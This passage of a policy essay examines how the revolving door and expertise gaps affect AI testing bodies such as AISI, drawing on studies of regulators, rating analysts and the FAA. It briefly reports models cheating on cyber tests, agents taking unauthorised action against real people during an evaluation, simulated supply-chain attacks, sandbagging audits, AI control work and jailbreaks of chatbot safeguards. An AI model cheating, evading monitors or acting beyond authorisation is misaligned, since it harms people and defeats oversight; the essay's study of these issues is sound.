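Some evidence also pointed to capture. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyers were based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the defence firms employed more former SEC lawyers. In a smaller set of 195 observations, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were not systematically tougher or more lenient than the others. This is mildly reassuring about recruits from developers, though the sample is small and the lawyers had worked for law firms, not for the companies they were suing.

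A more serious weakness is that the study covers only cases the SEC brought to court. The biggest favour an official can do is to drop a case early, and that would not appear in the data. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that current and former SEC staff had been in contact long before investigations reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues could test for this only indirectly, by looking at heavily publicised cases, which would be harder to drop, and they found no difference. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive, which seems fair.

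### Credit-rating analysts

Credit-rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts do work similar to that of a public scrutiny body. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and some later go to work for those borrowers or for the banks that arrange the borrowing.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. A company's finances have probably improved if every agency becomes more optimistic about it, but favouritism is more likely if the only agency to do so is the one whose analyst is about to join the company. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but there was no evidence that they inflated other companies' ratings.

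The effect was fairly small, about 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. An earlier version of the study, as deHaan and colleagues summarise it, found that these analysts had generally been tough on their future employers until their last year. If AI testers behave the same way, checking their final year of work would be more useful than averaging over their whole time at the institute.

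In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) found evidence for both hypotheses at the rating agency Moody's. The study followed 245 analysts who rated 24,406 securities backed by pools of loans between 2000 and 2009. More than a quarter of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's. A separate team at Moody's revised the ratings over time, and Kempf used the size of those revisions to measure how accurate the original analyst had been.

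Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to get a job at one of the banks, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. To separate effort from ability, Kempf compared each analyst's accuracy at times when a move to a bank was more or less likely. One comparison used sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff, and another used the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other types of security. When the chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

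But analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were also more likely to get a job at that bank. They therefore had reason to be accurate in general but optimistic about the deals of a bank they wanted to work for.

Kempf compares analysts with their colleagues, so an analyst can rank as more accurate even if the whole agency is too optimistic. These ratings come from the years around the 2008 financial crisis, when many highly rated securities of this kind failed. Comparing testers at an AI testing institute with one another would likewise not reveal that the institute as a whole was too gentle with developers, as it could be.

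### Bank regulators

The best-known study of bank regulators covers careers but not individual decisions. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. It found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and that more people also joined the agencies at those times. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have left when enforcement was strict.

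Lucca and colleagues offer another explanation, "regulatory schooling". Strict or complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable, so regulators may prefer complex rules to lenient ones. Similarly, an AI tester could favour elaborate testing requirements that developers would need former testers to meet. The tester's judgement would then be distorted, even though the requirements looked tough.

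The results held when the researchers compared states in the same year, so they do not simply reflect the national economy. But they provide little evidence about whether a particular examiner did a particular bank a favour. The same researchers warned readers in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) not to treat the findings as conclusive.

The CVs are better evidence about how long people stayed. About 88% of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The real fall may be smaller, because people are more likely to leave a short job off their CV if they held it 25 years ago. Regulators with more education left sooner, and departures to the private sector rose when the economy was strong.

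Researchers have also studied what firms gain from the revolving door. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced hiring a former regulator. Investors might have valued either the regulators' expertise or their influence. Lewis (2017) reports in *Have some money* that the firms' measured risk fell in the quarter after the hire and that they did more to manage it, which suggests that investors valued expertise.

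### What happens when industry pay rises

A public body can lose its best people even if none of them does a company a favour. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, model how people of differing ability choose between banking and regulation. Regulation offers some of them a benefit besides pay, such as public service or a chance to learn. The model predicts that bankers will be more skilled than regulators on average and that their pay will depend more on performance.

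Here is a simplified version for AI testers, with invented numbers. Suppose researchers have ability scores from 1 to 10, and developers pay £20,000 a year for each point. A public body pays everyone £80,000 a year, and its staff value the work at another £40,000. The public job is worth £120,000 to them, so anyone who scores below 6 prefers it.

If developers raise their pay by 20%, to £24,000 a point, the dividing line falls to 5. The public body then loses everyone who scores between 5 and 6, who were its best researchers. To keep them, it would have to raise pay by 30%, to £104,000. Its percentage rise has to be larger than the developers' because the value that staff place on the work has not gone up.

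Bond and Glode predict the same movement during financial booms, when banks draw the best people out of regulation and misbehaviour increases. When they extend the model to whole careers, young regulators build skills and the best of them switch to banking in mid-career. This fits the finding that educated regulators left sooner, though the model does not prove that pay was the reason.

The main simplification in the invented example is that everyone has the same preferences. Geoffrey Irving's account of joining AISI suggests that some very able researchers would refuse a developer's offer at almost any price. Still, the model reveals a problem that conflict-of-interest rules cannot solve and a long cooling-off period might make worse.

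### Would a ban help?

De Chiara and Schwarz argue from their model that closing the revolving door can end this form of capture but creates other inefficiencies. How large those inefficiencies are depends on how much effort the prospect of an outside job motivates.

Suppose developers' models contain 100 serious faults. Testers who are free to join developers find 80 of them but play down 5 in the models of likely employers, so they report 75 properly. If a ban on such moves ended the favouritism but made testers less keen to show their skill, they might find only 70, and the public would be worse off. But if the testers had played down 15 faults without the ban, they would have reported only 65 properly, and the ban would be an improvement.

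Kempf concludes that a narrower restriction would do less damage than a general ban. It would bar analysts only from joining companies they had recently rated, so they would still have other employers to impress. The argument is sensible, but Kempf did not observe analysts under different restrictions, so the study does not test it. The studies of patent examiners, SEC lawyers and bank regulators also did not compare officials who faced a ban with similar officials who did not.

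The American ban on senior officials lobbying their former agencies starts at a particular salary, so researchers could make that comparison between people just above and just below the threshold. They would have to check whether officials were avoiding promotion to stay below it, and the results would apply to limits on lobbying more than to limits on research jobs.

### Where former AI officials go

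Most evidence about officials who worked on AI concerns where they went next. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, studied 27 former US federal chief AI officers. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them.

That finding can't show whether they favoured anyone. People could have helped a future employer or treated every company fairly, whether they had always been heading for industry or had changed direction. Chief AI officers also do a different job from model testers. They coordinate their agency's use of AI, promote innovation and manage the risks, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The sample has only 27 people, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of any result.

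The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, tracks moves between the Biden administration and the AI industry. Beaty (2026) published the group's list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, in August and updated it in September. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, published in the group's newsletter, Dardari (2026) argued that the revolving door helps the industry obtain lax regulations and lucrative contracts.

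The tracker can identify people whose earlier decisions deserve a closer look. To find favouritism, a researcher would have to examine those decisions and compare them with those of officials who did not leave for AI companies. The number of moves is a poor guide by itself, because it would rise as the industry grew even if every official had behaved properly. The tracker also covers only former Biden officials, so it can't be used to compare administrations.

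### How far the findings apply to AI testers

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) emphasises that the revolving door's effects differ between agencies. These effects could be different in AI testing because there are few employers, they offer valuable shares, and it is hard to tell whether a test was good.

A patent examiner can apply to many law firms, but a tester who wants to work on frontier models has perhaps five leading developers to choose from. Any of them could be a future employer, so the leniency that examiners showed nearby firms is more worrying here. It would also be harder to detect, because the patent study compared likely employers with other firms, and a tester who was equally lenient with all five developers would show no difference. Kempf's narrower restriction would also lose much of its advantage, since a tester who had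 recently examined all five could not join any of them.

Company shares make a later job at a developer more valuable, which strengthens both the temptation to please the developer and the incentive to impress it. We can't tell from the pay gap alone which effect is larger. But the gap makes Bond and Glode's prediction more worrying, because it gives even honest testers more reason to leave. The patent results suggest that favouritism would be greatest while developers are competing hard for staff.

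Capture is easier to hide because tests are hard to judge. Later corrections can expose a bad credit rating, but if a tester fails to make a chatbot produce a dangerous recipe, it may never become clear whether the model was safe or the tester gave up too soon. This makes it hard for the public to reward careful work.

An AI developer may be well placed to judge a tester's skill, because AISI shares the weaknesses it finds and the developer's engineers can see how clever the test was. The developer also benefits from learning about a fault in private, before criminals find it. Finding faults is therefore a good way for a tester to earn a job offer. The developer's interests change when the institute decides how serious a fault is or whether to publish it. If favouritism occurs at an AI institute, it seems more likely to affect those decisions than the search for faults.

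This is a reason to expect testers to behave better than patent examiners during the search, but it is only an inference from the incentives. The value of a favour also depends on the agency's powers. AISI cannot block a model's release, so a favour from one of its testers is worth less than a patent. The EU AI Office can enforce the law, so a favourable assessment from it could save a developer a great deal of money.

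### Records that could settle the question

An AI institute could test both hypotheses by keeping better records. For each assessment, it would need to record a code for each tester, the developer's name, the hours spent, the faults found, the severity rating and whether the institute published the result. When a tester left, it would add the new employer and the date. If several qualified testers had no conflict of interest, the institute could choose between them at random, much as the patent office allocates applications.

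The institute could also copy the separate correction team at Moody's by having a second group retest a sample of models without seeing the first group's results. It should send some of those retests to outside testers, such as those at another country's institute, to detect leniency shared by the whole institute.

The institute would need years to collect enough ratings to detect such a difference. Suppose testers normally rate 65% of faults as minor, and the figure rises by 8.5 percentage points for a future employer, the same gap as in the patent study. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the institute would need about 460 ratings of future employers' faults and another 460 for comparison. If 11 testers a year went to developers, as in the earlier example of a paid waiting period, and each had rated 20 of their future employer's faults, collecting enough would take just over two years.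 In practice it would take longer, because ratings by the same person tend to resemble one another. AISI, the US center and the EU AI Office could collect enough sooner by pooling their records.

Because so few people leave, readers could easily work out which tester a code stood for. AISI could instead give the full records to an outside researcher bound by confidentiality, and publish only how testers, on average, treated their future employers and other developers. Developers might object to sharing details of faults in unreleased models, but the researcher could wait until those models were public and the faults fixed. In the meantime, AISI could publish how many testers leave each year and how many of them join developers, without any developer's permission.

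## Whether a verifier can stay competent when developers hold the expertise

An impartial tester can still miss a fault because they don't understand the model well enough, and conflict-of-interest rules don't fix that. Most of the people who would notice the fault work for developers, so a public verifier (a scrutiny body that checks claims about AI) has to keep up with advances made mostly outside its own organisation.

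A verifier needs four things to be competent, and it can lose any one of them while keeping the others. The first is general research skill, which is the ability to design an experiment, write its code and tell a real effect from noise. Universities teach this skill, and it lasts for most of a career. The second, knowledge of current training methods, is much scarcer and goes out of date quickly. The third is access to models. Testers can do little without it, and a developer can withdraw that access overnight. The fourth is knowledge of the policy field, such as how investors respond to a tax on capital gains, which comes from economists who may never have tested a frontier model.

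In the tax example, a body without machine learning researchers might notice that an elasticity of 0.2 looked low but miss that the model had changed the figure to suit the minister. A body without economists might ask the model the same question 50 times, get the same answer every time and approve a wrong estimate.

### Why a verifier has to do research

The best-known argument for doing research in order to understand other people's comes from *Absorptive Capacity*, a 1990 paper about companies by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, much as a student who has mastered algebra finds calculus easier. A firm's research therefore leads to its own discoveries and also helps it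 understand a rival's.

Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms could learn to use outside knowledge by doing research, running a factory or sending staff on advanced courses. But they doubted that a firm could simply buy this ability by hiring a few people or paying consultants, because colleagues also have to understand the knowledge and fit it to the firm's own work. When a field is difficult and changes fast, one well-informed person explaining it to everybody else isn't enough. By that reasoning, the EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser can't make the Office competent without a team that understands the advice.

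They also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to see why the next development matters, and so see no reason to start investing again. A two-year hiring freeze could therefore set a verifier back by more than two years.

Their evidence was indirect. Using data on American manufacturers, they found that firms' research spending varied with how hard it was to learn from outside knowledge, as the theory predicted, but they didn't measure how much better the firms understood other people's work as a result. Companies are also more likely than a public verifier to discover their mistakes, because a firm that misreads a rival's discovery will eventually lose sales, while a verifier may never find out that it misread a test.

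AISI's own research provides more direct examples. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its publications, reports that standard tests cap how much computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the cap changes both the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of AI progress. In July 2026 the institute also reported finding cheating in all its tests of models' cyber abilities. A body that only read developers' score tables would have had little reason to ask about either problem, and could have underrated a model because of a low cap or overrated one that had cheated.

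### Practising a field and discussing it

Following an expert conversation takes much less knowledge than doing the expert's job. In a 2002 paper, *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field seriously with its contributors but not to do the work.

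Collins is a sociologist who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. In an experiment that Nature reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. The experiment was small, and it tested conversation without asking Collins to find a fault in a detector.

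This suggests that some of a verifier's staff can ask developers sensible questions without ever having trained a large model. But people acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with practitioners, and developers keep their latest methods secret. A verifier's staff may therefore hear current talk about training only from colleagues who have recently left a developer. If those colleagues leave and nobody similar replaces them, the staff's questions will gradually become out of date.

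The table applies the distinction to the three checks on a tax estimate, and its last row adds a check on the developer's claims. Suppose the developer says its model never saw the results of a 2024 tax change, so an accurate answer about that change was a real forecast. To check this, the verifier would need the training records and someone who knew how the results could have entered the training data through a later article or a summary written by another model.

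| Check | What staff must be able to practise | What it is enough to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tax statistics, data engineering | How the developer filters its training data |
| Reliability of the model | Experiments, statistics, adversarial testing | How the developer trained the model |
| Reasoning | Public economics, reading code | How training shapes a model's written explanations |
| Developer's claims about training | Training and probing models, auditing training data | The developer's commercial plans |

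For the first three checks, a verifier needs people who practise testing or economics, but not many who have recently trained a frontier model, which makes recruitment easier. A few would still help, because people who have trained models will think of faults that others would not. They could suggest what to look for, and a larger group of testers could search for it.

### AISI's technical record

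AISI has shown that a public body can do the testing. The Star reported that AISI's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These results show that AISI's testers are capable, but they are weaker evidence than they first seem because the safeguards were also poor. Outside researchers with far fewer resources often find gaps too, as a group of Italian academics did by putting dangerous requests into verse.

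AISI's work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a harder test. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's software. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It may have received the model earlier, so the work may have taken longer than six days.

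The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. This mattered because sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and few others could check. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed all the public evidence it could find in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear gain in finding them. Epoch's review broadly supports AISI's conclusion, although the two aren't fully independent because the public evidence included AISI's results.

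Since then AISI has built harder tests with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyberattacks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, simulates a better-defended network, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test is useful because it clearly separates the newer models from the earlier one. AISI ran it with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so it measured what the models could do rather than what OpenAI lets ordinary customers do with them.

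AISI was less good at predicting how long the Zero Energy test would last. It had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete from eight months to 4.7, and the next two models it reported on beat both trends.

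Suppose AISI builds a test four times as long as the hardest task that current models can complete. Models would need two doublings to reach it, which would take 16 months at the first estimate but just over nine at the second. Even if nobody left, the team would have to build tests almost twice as often to keep up.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free testing software (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Their adoption is a reasonable sign of quality, because specialists who found the software poor could easily use something else.

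### What outsiders can research

Geoffrey Irving's change of mind, described earlier, bears on whether a verifier needs to be inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving lists work that is still easiest to do at a developer, including research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards across a huge number of attempts, or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. Irving now sees this work as one part of safety research, although developers' staff can easily come to see it as the part that matters.

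AI control is an example of work outside that slice. It studies how to limit the damage from an AI system that may be working against its users. When AISI began this research, no developer had such defences, so one group of AISI researchers simulated them and another tried to defeat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems to monitor their AI agents, and by July 2026 AISI was testing frontier companies' internal monitors.

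AISI had therefore built up experience before there was anything real to check, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict. This doesn't show that AISI's research prompted the companies to act. Irving also had an interest in the conclusion, having left to start an independent research organisation. But his essay is more persuasive than an advertisement because he admits an earlier mistake and concedes that some work belongs in companies.

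### What AISI does not see

The case against AISI's competence starts with how much developers reveal about training, on which The Star and AISI give conflicting accounts. Both accounts could be partly true. Tests of internal monitors show that some companies let AISI see more than a finished model, but not that AISI can inspect training data or the rewards that shaped a model's behaviour.

This gap is becoming more serious. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models. A body that first sees a model a few weeks before release can't catch a problem that arose inside the company months earlier. The same document says AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee it.

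In November AISI wrote to the prime minister that there was no reliable evidence today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Developers lack this evidence too, so hiring all their best researchers would not give it to a verifier.

AISI has also lost control of a test. During a routine cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Kahn argued that the incident was one reason AISI itself needed much more scrutiny. AISI disclosed what had happened, tightened the security of its tests and in October published an investigation of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved that way. The disclosure counts in its favour, but a verifier that can't contain the models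 it tests lacks an important part of general research skill. Developers have had similar incidents, so more experience of building models might not have prevented this one.

### Withheld models in September 2026

AISI's access to models proved less secure than its skills. On 10 September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

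*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. Anthropic may therefore have been following its government's wishes rather than avoiding a test.

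The number of models AISI missed is less clear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second refusal by Anthropic, which had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but neither company confirmed it. OpenAI did not withhold everything, since the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes tests AISI ran before that model's public release. AISI may have run those tests before the White House made its request.

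The dispute was short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the American government.

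Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports and probably an underestimate. AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 on 10 September, at least 31 days before the reversal. If a new generation of models arrives every four months, as Lionel Tarassenko's estimate implies, the interruption lasted at least a quarter of a generation.

The December results on GPT-6.2 Astra confirm that OpenAI again gave AISI unusually deep access, since the public can't switch off that model's safeguards. The evidence that Anthropic did the same is weaker, because the government did not name the models AISI was testing in October, and AISI wrote in December that it expected to run Zero Energy on other companies' models.

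Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, which is hard to dispute. They also point out that giving it a legal right to models would require legislation, but a British law might not have solved this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company that had to choose between that law and a White House request might not sell the model in Britain. The EU AI Office's powers have a similar limit, because they cover models that developers put on the European market, and Mythos 5.1 was available only in the United States.

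A verifier that loses early access to models doesn't immediately lose its skills. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test public models on release day, as any customer can, and practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A body that every developer refused to help would therefore be one or two generations behind on the models it could fully control. Its testers would stay in practice, but it would issue its warnings after the public already had the model.

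### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal powers that AISI lacks, and still failed to understand the Boeing 737 MAX, which it approved. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' staff because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees approved much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that an FAA office with about 45 people was overseeing about 1,500 Boeing staff in this system, or about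 one person for every 33 staff.

The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Delegating that many would have been reasonable if the FAA had kept the riskiest parts for itself, but its engineers did not fully understand MCAS. Boeing had presented the software as a modest change to an existing system, and later made it much more powerful.

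A 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". Several of Boeing's authorised representatives learned of this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

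The FAA may have had enough staff even at a ratio of 33 to one, since American aviation had become extremely safe while relying on delegation, and most of those 1,500 people were probably doing routine work well. The more important failure was that the FAA no longer knew enough to recognise which 12 plans, or which parts of the other 79, it most needed to examine itself. Congress later tightened the rules, in part by giving the FAA a say in which employees a manufacturer could appoint.

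Unlike the FAA, AISI runs its own tests instead of approving the developer's. A verifier that relied mainly on system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with their models, would be much closer to the FAA's position. In Norway, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was in several system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without testing the models. Such a reading can reveal that a developer left out the number of test runs, but not that a reported number is wrong.

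Aviation also shows that a regulator needs expertise as well as a legal right to information. The FAA could have demanded the record of the simulator session, but someone there had to know that MCAS was worth asking about.

### Why fiscal offices find it easier

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) manage with fairly small staffs. The CBO employs about 275 people. The OBR has around 50, including the three members of the committee that leads it. It relies heavily on tax and welfare officials to draft each costing. Its own staff then question the assumptions, ask for changes and decide whether to endorse the result.

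The OBR's method looks a little like the FAA's, since the people who want the policy also supply most of the analysis. It works better partly because economists have many possible employers. Universities, banks, central banks, consultancies and think tanks all train them, and much of what they know is in textbooks and journals. If five OBR economists left for one bank, the OBR could recruit replacements elsewhere who knew the same methods. The departures would also create no obvious conflict of interest, because the bank did not write the costings.

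Both offices also have legal rights to information. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 lets the CBO obtain data and estimates from federal agencies, although privacy law obstructed some requests until Congress amended it in 2024. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives the OBR access to any government information it reasonably needs.

| | CBO | OBR | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
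| Staff | About 275 | About 50 | About 250 in August 2025 |
| Other employers of its specialists | Many, in several sectors | Many, in several sectors | A few developers, plus universities and nonprofits |
| Legal right to what it checks | Yes, from federal agencies | Yes, from government | No |
| How mistakes come to light | Later revenue and spending | Later revenue and spending, outside reviews | Retests and incidents, or never |

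AISI has about five times as many staff as the OBR, but its judgements are harder to check against outcomes. Each year the OBR compares its forecasts with what happened and publishes an account of where they went wrong. The 2011 Act also requires an outside review of the OBR's work at least once every five years. AISI has no equivalent of tax receipts to show that a model it judged safe was safe.

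The fiscal offices' advantages would only partly carry over to AI-written advice. If the Treasury used a model to cost a tax change, the OBR could ask for the government's records, including the questions officials asked the model and every answer they received. But the 2011 Act gives the OBR no obvious right to test the developer's model, so it might be unable to check the model's reliability.

### The minimum a verifier needs

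These cases suggest that a verifier needs four things. It needs a core of practising researchers, because the FAA had legal power but too little technical understanding. It needs guaranteed access to models, because AISI had the researchers but still lost access for a time. It also needs outside reviewers to find mistakes that its whole staff share, and policy specialists to find mistakes unrelated to AI.

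The core can be fairly small. Suppose the verifier needs five specialities, such as adversarial testing and the study of training methods. Each needs three people, so that one is still available if another leaves while the third has a conflict of interest. By the earlier turnover arithmetic, each post is productive 78% of the time with two-year stays and three-month delays, so keeping 15 researchers at work would take 20 posts. At the top of AISI's ordinary pay scale, those would cost about £3.3 million a year in salaries and employer pension contributions, or 5% of AISI's budget. The number of specialities is a guess, and AISI needs far more people because it tests many models for many dangers.

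A verifier's researchers would need to spend part of their time on their own research as well as on the assessments ministers request. Otherwise they would slowly lose the ability to do research in the field, even if they could still discuss it. Software can save them time. AISI has released one tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough and another that helps staff follow what an AI agent did. A verifier could also use AI models to look for errors, but it should avoid using a developer's model as the only check on that developer.

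Guaranteed access is easier to arrange for models used in policy advice than for pre-release safety tests, because the government is the customer and does not have to persuade a company to share an unreleased product. A finance ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the contract gives the verifier the version and settings the ministry uses, along with a record of every answer. The contract should also stop the developer from replacing the model without notice, since test results for last month's version might not hold for this month's. The verifier would get training records only if the contract required them, and a developer might refuse that clause or charge a great deal for it.

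Outside reviewers could come from another country's institute, a university or a nonprofit, and AISI already has suitable partners. It assessed a Chinese model jointly with the US center in 2026 and has agreements with the Australian and German governments. Contractors can do some of the same work, provided a public employee can judge it. Reviewers need to repeat part of the testing, because a panel that reads only the final report would be as limited as someone reading a system card.

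A hypothetical example shows why no condition can replace another. Suppose 40% of the errors in AI-written tax advice concern data or economics, 40% concern the model's reliability, and 20% can be found only with training records. Suppose also that a body employing only machine learning researchers catches 80% of the reliability errors, or 32% of all errors. Raising that rate to 90% would add 4 percentage points. Hiring economists who catch 80% of the data and economics errors would add 32 points, and obtaining the training records could add another 16 at the same 80% rate.

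By this standard, a verifier of policy advice could stay competent while developers employ most frontier researchers, because it would need to find errors in a model's output but wouldn't need to be able to build the model. Staying competent is harder for a body that must judge whether a developer is training its next model safely, because that work depends on knowledge and records the developer controls.

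### How to tell whether a verifier is competent

A blind error-finding test would measure a verifier's ability to catch mistakes more directly than staff numbers, doctorates and former employers, which are easy to publish but reveal little about it. An outside reviewer would prepare packets of AI-written advice, plant errors in some, and mix them all into the verifier's ordinary work. Staff would know that such tests happened, but not when.

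The reviewer must count false alarms as well as errors found. Suppose 20 of 40 packets contain an error. One team flags 16 of the faulty packets and 3 of the sound ones. Another flags 19 of the faulty packets but also 15 of the sound ones. The second team found more errors, but it flagged 34 of the 40 packets, and a ministry would soon learn to ignore it. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives the first team 65 percentage points and the second 20.

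A single round would give only a rough estimate of the team's detection rate. If the team found 16 of 20 errors, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the reviewer should combine several rounds before comparing years. The packets should cover data, reliability and reasoning separately, because a team could score well overall without ever catching bad economics.

Planted errors include only mistakes that the reviewer can imagine. Using real advice that later proved wrong would make some of the packets more realistic. Another team could also train a model with a hidden fault and see whether the machine learning staff find it. AISI has already run such an exercise, an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting models that deliberately perform below their ability.

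A second measure would show how much of a developer's evidence the verifier can check. The reviewer could pick ten claims at random from a system card and ask the verifier to reproduce them. If the verifier confirmed four and lacked the access to test the other six, it should publish both numbers, because reporting only that it had found no errors would be true but misleading. The verifier could also publish the dates on which it requested and received each model, so that readers wouldn't have to work out the length of an interruption from newspaper reports.

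The verifier could check how much it depends on individual researchers by repeating an old assessment without the person who led it. If the remaining staff can't reproduce the result from the saved code and notes, the verifier will lose the missing knowledge when that researcher leaves. It is better to learn this while the researcher still works there and can explain what is missing.
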